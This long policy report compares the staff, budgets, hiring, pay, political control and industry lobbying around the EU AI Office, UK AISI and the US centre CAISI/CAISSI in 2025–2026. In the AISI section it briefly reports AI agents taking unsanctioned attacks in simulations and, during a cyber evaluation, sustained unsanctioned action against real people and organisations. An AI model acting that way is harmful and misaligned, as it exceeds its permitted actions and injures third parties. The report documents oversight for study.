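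By November 2026 none of this had visibly reached the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still gave its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That fraction is roughly right, though one-ninth is closer, since the British budget of £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. The American budget timetable may explain the delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* was still only a recommendation. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, the Energy Department was operating at 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law that ran until 11 December. If the same law covers the Commerce Department, CAISSI would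 have had to wait too.

If each examiner costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for only 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The number could be higher if NIST covers some salaries from its other AI money.

The table gives the most recent figure for each body, with an older or conflicting one where it matters.

| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | Yearly budget | Legal powers over developers | Sources |
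|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | About 145 (August 2026), including 71 in the two supervising units | No total given | €46.5m (reported autumn 2025, period not stated) | Can demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines | Dagens PS; Politis; Transformer; Christoph |
| AI safety unit, within the AI Office | 36 (July 2026); "over 40" (Virkkunen, mid-2026) | A majority (mid-2026) | Within the AI Office's budget | Those of the AI Office | Stan; Pisonero Hernández |
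| AISI | About 250 (August 2025) | About 90 (August 2025); more than 100 (undated, later) | £66m (undated) | None; access is voluntary | Transformer; AI Security Institute |
| CAISSI | No total given | No total given | Up to $10m (fiscal 2026) | None; access is voluntary | Federal Budget IQ; ABC News |

The AI Office has the strongest powers of these bodies, but it has fewer people and probably less money than AISI, which has no such powers. The difference is partly reasonable, because AISI does a good deal of original research and the AI Office can make companies do some of the work by demanding documents. But the AI Office also has to defend its decisions in court, which takes lawyers and time that a research institute does not need.

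### How the bodies hire

The EU posts planned for 2027 are for contract agents, who are temporary employees ranking below permanent officials. Technical specialists and lawyers start at the higher of the two grades on offer, and paralegals start at the lower. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second.

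The European Commission also sets out a slow hiring process. Candidates register in a central recruitment database and fill in a separate form, which in this case was due by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes vacant, the office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. Posts open over the course of 2027, so someone who applied in September 2026 could wait more than a year for an answer, which few people with an offer from a frontier developer would do.

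Even if nobody resigned, the roughly 40 people who join during 2027 would all reach the six-year limit during 2033, just when they knew the companies best. The Commission could keep some of them by offering other kinds of post. In May 2025 it advertised a different type of contract, for temporary agents in the compliance unit at administrator grades AD5 to AD12 (European Commission, 2025).

Nationality further limits the choice of candidates. There is pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities among the staff, according to Transformer, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires it. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that there are very few European AI specialists, many of whom have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks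 of AI, says that some candidates took other jobs while waiting several months for the Commission to decide.

The Commission was slow to fill two senior posts in its AI Office. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so the head of the AI Office ran it as well, tportal reports. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

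Still, the AI Office has attracted good people. The safety unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. At least two people left the office for AISI in 2025. When public bodies recruit from one another, each may report successful hires without adding to the total number of people who inspect AI developers.

AISI has more freedom. It advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles, and the government set it up to avoid much of the usual civil service procedure. But foreign researchers may still have trouble getting security clearance. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, explains in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that clearance can take a long time and often requires long residence in Britain. Experts without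 it cannot share what they know in classified settings. AISI could therefore hire a specialist in biological weapons who cannot attend the meetings where that knowledge matters most.

Wallich also argues that some practices that usually make hiring fairer, such as hiding names and asking every applicant the same questions, may cause recruiters to overlook someone with a rare technical skill. This is plausible in a field so small that a candidate's published work may reveal more than an interview. But the same practices protect against hiring friends, a real danger when examiners and developers come from the same circles. AISI has tried a compromise called "Class Approvals", which speeds up hiring while keeping interviews and outside checks.

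Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays appeal more to people who expect to return to industry, and they bring in recent knowledge of how developers work. They also guarantee turnover. If every examiner stayed exactly two years and start dates were evenly spread, half the staff would leave each year, and most would soon need another job in a field with few employers. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment as well.

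### What they pay

AI Office vacancies in autumn 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. EU staff pay very little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they appear. Technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn packages worth more than $1 million, over eight times the top salary advertised by the AI Office, and a few have received hundreds of millions.

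This comparison exaggerates the gap for many posts. It sets the pay for ordinary government vacancies against that of the industry's most sought-after people, and company packages often include shares whose value may fall. The gap would be smaller for lawyers and project managers. But the comparison is probably about right for people who can design tests of whether a model is hiding its abilities, because developers want to hire them too. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, says the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "they don't compete" in this one.

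The obstacle to paying the safety unit's staff more is the Commission's fixed pay scale, which, as Baneth explains, leaves little room to bid for people from industry. A large exception for AI specialists would also annoy colleagues who supervise banks or medicines and have tempting offers of their own. The money would not be hard to find. An extra €200,000 a year for each of the unit's 36 people would cost €7.2 million, while Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion.

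AISI can pay more than a normal civil service post, which is probably one reason it built a technical team faster than the AI Office. Its flexible rules, wider choice of nationalities and London location also helped, but a comparison of two organisations can't show how much each factor contributed. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI, and few people make a move like that for the salary. Wallich thinks the institute's mission attracts strong specialists despite the constraints. Pay may matter more for keeping people than for recruiting them, as rents rise and former colleagues become rich.

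### Computing power and borrowed experts

An examiner who tests a model through the developer's API uses the developer's computers. Receiving the model's weights gives the examiner deeper access, but it requires more trust, and the examiner has to provide the machines, of which a frontier model needs a great many.

The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in two national programmes, the AI Research Resource and a project to build exascale supercomputers. That figure is the value of machines shared with other researchers, not an addition to the institute's £66 million budget, though even a small share of them would be useful. The AI Office is advertising for specialists in computing hardware and in protecting model weights, which fits with the Commission's admission in September 2026 that it was still building its secure test environments.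 CAISSI's $10 million would not buy much computing, so the centre presumably depends on the companies or on other parts of government when a test needs a large machine.

All three bodies can also borrow people. The EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held its first meeting around the start of enforcement. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and its members can serve as the office's outside testers. The members have other jobs. If each gave ten days a year, the panel would add 600 days of work, or a little less than three full-time posts, to a unit of 36. Its members are more useful for specific questions, such as whether a test for biological risks measures the right thing, than for routine supervision.

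ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. In Britain, AISI can distribute more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. Grants help develop new tests but are less useful when a company gives the government two weeks with an unreleased model, because outside teams may lack clearance and have their own timetables.

### What headcount leaves out

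A fully staffed unit can still lack some of the skills it needs. Virkkunen described the safety unit's expertise as particularly strong in cybersecurity, but the unit must also judge chemical and biological risks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The 2027 recruitment covers all of these, which suggests the Commission knows about the gaps. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has warned the office against spending all its effort on cyber attacks and loss of control just because they make headlines. The two units have 71 people between them, so moving a team to the latest emergency leaves something else unsupervised.

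Qualifications are an imperfect guide too. Matthieu Delescluse, the safety unit's head since January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and spent much of his career on telecoms policy and research funding. He has no direct experience in AI safety. But the unit has to get information from reluctant companies and get decisions through the Commission, and a long career there may be better preparation for that than running model evaluations. His inexperience would be a serious problem only if his staff could not explain test results, or if he could not tell when they were wrong.

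Having more staff does not guarantee that an oversight body can get access to a model. AFP reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders affected it in 2026. Anthropic had offered access to ENISA. An EU official admitted that it could happen again. Doubling the safety unit's staff would not have shortened the delay, because the obstacle was a decision in Washington.

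A headcount also doesn't show whether developers change anything when examiners find a fault. AISI says that its access to companies enables it to support their safety decisions. This may well be true, but it is the institute's own description. A Commission spokesman said in October 2026 that the AI Act had already forced companies to hand over information, but declined to give details. Better evidence of an inspectorate's influence would be a record of a dated finding, the developer's plans before it received the finding, and what it did afterwards.

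## Departures and political control: the public record since 2025

Between February 2025 and November 2026 the American centre lost three directors, and the Trump administration renamed it twice. AISI changed directors and narrowed its remit, and the AI Office waited months to test one of the most capable American models. Much of the information about the American centre comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so some parts of its history are far better documented than others.

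### From safety institute to standards centre

Elizabeth Kelly announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving as director of the US AI Safety Institute. Two weeks later, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15 per cent. The reported cuts targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts for the first year at an American agency. Because the institute was little more than a year old, it could have lost most of its staff to a general cut that had nothing to do with inspection.

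Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had responded to questions about the plan when Meyer wrote. The institute survived, and in late May Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that it would soon be renamed. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities. Within days Lutnick chose a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which left out "safety".

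The centre stayed inside the standards institute, according to the official notice from NIST (2025). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed this on behalf of the advocacy group ARI as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The centre kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted a year later, although others had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. It also published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As far as outsiders can tell, Lutnick's renaming changed the centre's public message more than its daily work.

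### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, then dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he was still being onboarded, while Axios reported that he left after four days in the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

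The department confirmed only part of this. One of its officials thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The reported reason for the change comes from unnamed sources, but it is plausible because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

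The White House may have had an ordinary concern about a director judging his former employer, but a background at a developer did not disqualify everyone. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had also worked at OpenAI. This suggests that the objection was to Anthropic in particular, and that the episode was political control. There is no good case for calling it capture, because nothing public shows that a rival company asked for Burns's removal.

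Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios, whose *Trump AI security agency head resigns* also quotes an official as saying that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, a claim Axios could not easily check. In April, in the statement Mitchell quoted, the department's spokesman had called Fall the "next Director" without mentioning a short term. Both could be true if the department had planned a temporary appointment without announcing it.

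Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but ABC News reported on 8 November that it still had not. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, which must limit the time he can give to a small testing centre.

The second renaming has a simpler explanation. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official material (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026), and by mid-October the centre was called CAISSI. NIST's online description of its work still opens with the sentence from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name is therefore weak evidence of how the administration wants companies inspected.

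### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The Journal's sources linked the pause to fears that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the order, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

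The pause was supposed to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, the order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber attacks. These bodies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

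CAISI is not on that list, and some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. An innocent explanation for a pause is that the government would want to settle what is classified before publishing more. But classification also protects officials and companies from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot check whether a particular finding is dangerous or merely awkward.

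Budd wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and sent Lutnick only a copy. He supported the NSA's work but wanted the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek. His office made the request public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

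The centre has since resumed some publication, if it ever fully stopped. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The assessment found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of an American model released in February, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. Later that month the centre and AISI jointly published an assessment of another open-weight model, Kimi K3.

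In October the centre and two security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. The practices include keeping evidence, shutting down the activity and notifying the government. The guidance is useful, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

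The Associated Press's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad, though the centre seems to have published no evaluation of an American model. NIST's list of AI news contained none as of mid-November, but the list is incomplete, since it also omitted the GLM-5.2 assessment.

This gap may be older than the June order. The two earlier evaluations that Budd cites, from September 2025 and May 2026, both concerned DeepSeek. In UK AISI's list of publications, the last joint evaluation of an American model covered OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, before Trump took office.

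The centre publishes on Chinese models but not American ones, which looks like favouritism towards domestic industry, though there are other possible reasons. A report on an open-weight model gives attackers less, because they can already download and study the model, and American developers may have shared unreleased models on condition of secrecy. Neither reason explains why the centre could not publish a short, general verdict once an American model is on sale, as AISI regularly does.

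### Closer to the White House

The White House's involvement in running the centre probably began well before the autumn. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with his department. That would have been around April, when Burns arrived and left. It would mean Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing, and it may explain why Budd wrote to him and Kratsios.

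Under the October plan, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters did not name the three, and neither the White House nor the department had commented when it published. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which may be the same arrangement. The two news organisations relied on separate anonymous sources, so something of this kind is probably happening, but its exact form is not established.

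The publication order gives some support to critics who fear that politicians will alter or mute the centre's findings, because a White House official apparently restricted what the centre could tell the public. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such jobs.

The treatment of Mythos in 2026 gives some support to the opposite view, that the centre would gain prominence and perhaps money. The Commerce Department, which the centre is part of, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among officials, advisers and business leaders with access to the president. The centre's views might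 have been heard if it had had people inside the White House.

Both expectations could be right. The centre could gain influence over decisions but lose the freedom to publish, and its staff might even welcome that trade-off. The public would then have to trust officials to use the findings well.

Congress could write the centre into law, as the House bill would. Transformer argues that this would protect it from a hostile administration and help it attract staff. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a president's appointees from choosing its director or deciding what it publishes. The bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered putting it in a different department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

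### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the US financial markets regulator. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance is a member. Neither the chair nor any of the vice chairs runs CAISSI or NIST.

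The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report to the president, so the report would be due on 12 February 2027. Its subjects include standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty would be much better for inspectors than relying on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

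*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders have already warned companies that they will not tolerate late notification. It is unclear what they would do if a company notified them late. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force has no statutory authority. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Some of its members run agencies with their own powers, so it could still cause trouble for a company that ignored it. But the announcement gave it no role in enforcing the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

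In a television interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor suggested that third-party auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The government would then need inspectors who can tell a good audit from a bad one. CAISSI is the obvious place to find them, unless the task force builds a separate team. Michael is already setting up a system for developers to report incidents, and Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. CAISSI, which has no permanent director to argue its case, may soon answer in practice to NIST, two White House officials and the task force.

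The Force also has outside participants, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was previously Trump's AI czar. He held that post as a special government employee, a temporary status that lets people keep outside work. Unlike a former researcher such as Burns, an investor can have a continuing financial interest in how the government treats AI companies. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

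### AISI: a narrower remit and a new director

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris. The government said the institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and disinformation. The institute has not applied this limit strictly. It published a study in September 2025 on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and one in 2026 on models' tendency to flatter their users.

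Transformer reported that in September 2025 AISI appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. This was presumably Adam Beaumont, whom the institute was calling its director by December. An intelligence background suits the institute's emphasis on security and probably helps with access to classified work. It may also make the institute more comfortable with secrecy, though its output since then shows little sign of this.

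On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. AISI has also disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents it was testing during a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way and described the security changes it had made. The disclosure suggests that protecting its reputation was not AISI's main concern.

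The institute is nonetheless close to the companies it tests. UK AISI's review of 2025 describes a new research partnership with Google DeepMind that allows shared data access and joint publications. It also describes government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. A researcher who hopes to publish with a developer has some reason to be tactful about its models. The critical reports show that AISI can publish unwelcome findings, but readers cannot tell from them how many others it softened or left out.

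AISI's leaders also have personal ties to industry. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that grew into AISI, was a technology investor. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and a former OpenAI manager, also advises the prime minister on AI. Her advisory role may explain some of AISI's influence in government, which Transformer considers greater than CAISI's. It also places her close to a government that wants investment from the companies whose models she tests.

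### The AI Office and Washington

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and is not legally independent of it. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so a fine for an American developer can become part of those negotiations even if nobody in the office wants it to. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, has asked the Commission to guarantee the office "political backing, operational independence, resources, and technical staff". The office had long vacancies in its senior posts until 2026, which probably made it harder to defend its position within the Commission.

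An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Washington has already objected to European investigations under other laws, which ended in fines worth billions of dollars. This is one official's opinion, reported in The New Indian Express. The office has sent more than 30 requests for information since August, but requests carry little political risk. A large fine or a recall would better test whether American pressure works.

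The EU's months-long wait for access to Mythos shows a more direct kind of dependence. Before August 2026 the AI Office could only ask for access, and some of the wait probably fell in that period. But its new powers might not have helped, because although the Commission can fine Anthropic for refusing access, the company could hardly comply if American law forbade it to share the model.

AISI, which relies on voluntary access, had published an evaluation of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, by 20 April 2026. This is uncomfortable for European inspectors, because AISI has weaker powers than they do but evaluated a version of the model first. Britain also has reason to be cautious, since an American export order could presumably cut off AISI's access too.

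### Moves between developers and inspectors

The best-documented moves are from developers to government, such as Leung's from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving's from Google DeepMind. Kelly went the other way, joining Anthropic in 2025 after leaving the American institute.

The public record probably understates moves into industry, because public bodies have much more reason to announce that they have hired a well-known researcher than that a tester has left for a developer. The named cases are also too few, and the people in them too senior, to show whether testers are lenient toward future employers.

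General public-service rules cover some of the risk. American criminal law bars officials from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest, so a director who kept shares in Anthropic could not normally oversee a test of its models. Senior officials may not lobby their old department on someone else's behalf for a year after leaving, but they may join a developer immediately and advise it behind the scenes.

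The EU's Staff Regulations are stricter as written. Officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the institution can forbid work that would conflict with its interests. Britain's Business Appointment Rules require some departing civil servants to seek approval for outside jobs. Such rules are easier to apply to a bank supervisor, who can choose among hundreds of banks, than to an AI tester whose skills only a few companies want.

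### What departures say about the work

News outlets usually report the departure of a director but not of a tester. The public record is therefore too incomplete to calculate a turnover rate for any of the three bodies, or to tell whether the people who left were hard to replace. If five experienced biologists resigned from CAISI in the same month, the centre might lose more capacity than it did when Burns and Fall left, and outsiders might never hear about it.

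Some evidence suggests that testing can continue while the leadership changes. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, during Fall's short tenure and a month after the reported order to stop publishing. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that testing and research were continuing as before. This is reassuring about whether the centre can still produce work, though a prompt report can miss a serious fault.

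Developers' safety documents allow a rough comparison of AISI's and CAISI's results. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Leadership turmoil at CAISI may be part of the reason, but AISI also has several times the money and staff. The documents include only what companies chose to disclose, and CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities that the US government wanted to keep secret.

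A dismissal can also deter people from applying, and a list of departures would not show that damage. Burns's removal gave anyone at Anthropic a reason not to apply to CAISSI, and researchers elsewhere might reasonably wonder whether their own employer would be the next to fall out with the White House.

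## Industry influence: interviews, surveys and lobbying records

Developers can influence an inspectorate without meeting its staff. Legislators set its budget and powers, and ministers decide which risks it should look for, so developers often lobby both. Most of these conversations are private, so researchers have tried to reconstruct them from news reports, public comments, lobbying disclosures and interviews with people who follow AI policy.

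### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early study based on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024, when the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four with think-tank staff, three from the EU and one from Britain. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. Wei, Ezell and colleagues contacted nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

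Wei showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy, asked whether any were missing, and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of his co-authors coded the transcripts separately, and Wei and the remaining co-author settled the few disagreements. The table shows the number of interviews in which each main channel was identified as important.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
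|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss) | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy (lobbying and other direct contact) | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, which affects what they study |
| Information management (withholding or selecting information) | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
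| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be seen with "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose "misguided" regulation |

These numbers show which channels the interviewees noticed, not how much any channel changed policy, and the list probably prompted some of the answers. The sample was small and not random, and people at think tanks may be quick to see industry influence because they compete with companies for policymakers' attention.

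The examples are more useful than the counts. One interviewee described companies holding workshops for policymakers on which AI harms matter most. Another complained that companies judge whether a model is ethical mainly by the demographic diversity of the people in its generated images. If an inspectorate accepted that measure, its reports could be accurate but cover only a minor problem.

The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have more of the data, and that arguing on their terms "feels like you're just losing". McCarty's model predicts the same difficulty for agencies that oversee complex products. The staffer also said that technical experts in congressional offices make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, though that may simply be because they prevent bad laws. Another interviewee said that outside parties,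 which can include companies, pay for some government posts. A legislator who gets a technical adviser this way gains capacity but may also be exposed to industry influence.

Some interviewees thought the revolving door was not yet a serious problem. Others expected it to become serious once rules were in force, because a company's survival might then depend on how an agency interpreted a single line of law. One said that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older fields because they don't know what the various jobs at AI companies involve. Some training for ethics staff could fix this relatively easily.

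Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. The main fear was that industry would secure weak regulation or none. Interviewees discussed enforcement much less, and none thought companies were trying to shape the structure of the regulators. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. The last two findings may reflect when the study was done, since there were hardly any AI regulators to influence or befriend. The study is therefore better evidence about industry influence on Congress in 2024 than on inspectors in 2026.

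### What comments and news reports add

Public comments are one place to check whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material. American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. The model found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations that human readers identified, and about a fifth of what it extracted was wrong.

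In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with studies, at least in their comments.

Tran and colleagues' citation counts are a limited measure of overall influence, because a company that submitted its own test data without a reference would appear to have offered little. The counts also leave out what companies say in meetings. Other researchers they cite found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Even when an agency cites a comment, the comment may have had little influence. In a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love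 thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

Their method cannot support so strong a conclusion. The list includes hyping a technology and disregarding existing law, which a company can do without influencing any regulator. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from a researchers' discussion forum but only 3 per cent of the 75 from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24 and 5 per cent. When two people first coded each article separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common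 for 35. They resolved the differences by discussion and dropped the cases on which they could not agree, but another team might have reached quite different totals. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is most useful as a guide to where an investigator might look.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending each quarter. Anthropic's spending rose from $250,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to $1.01 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legilist, a site that reproduces the filings. OpenAI spent just under $3 million in 2025, about 70 per cent more than the year before, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

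Both companies then set records in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) covers the first quarter. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives totals for the first half of the year, from which the second-quarter figures below are derived. The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

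| Developer | All of 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.13m | $1.56m | About $1.97m | $2.11m | Legilist; PYMNTS; Infobae |
| OpenAI | Just under $3m | About $1m | About $1.2m | $1.53m | Particle.news; Axios; PYMNTS; Infobae |

Together they spent about $9.4 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as the $10 million that Congress allowed the American testing centre for all of fiscal 2026. The similarity reflects the centre's small budget more than the scale of the lobbying, much of which had nothing to do with inspection.

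The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated the $7.5 million in Infobae's headline as the third-quarter lobbying total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. The three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but those would not change the sum of the same three numbers. The group may have included payments to outside lobbying firms. The $5.79 million figure is safer to cite.

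The wider technology industry spends far more on lobbying. Eleven companies spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026, including $7.1 million by Meta, according to an analysis by the reform group Issue One, reported by Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, both among the eleven, together spent about an eighth of the total. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

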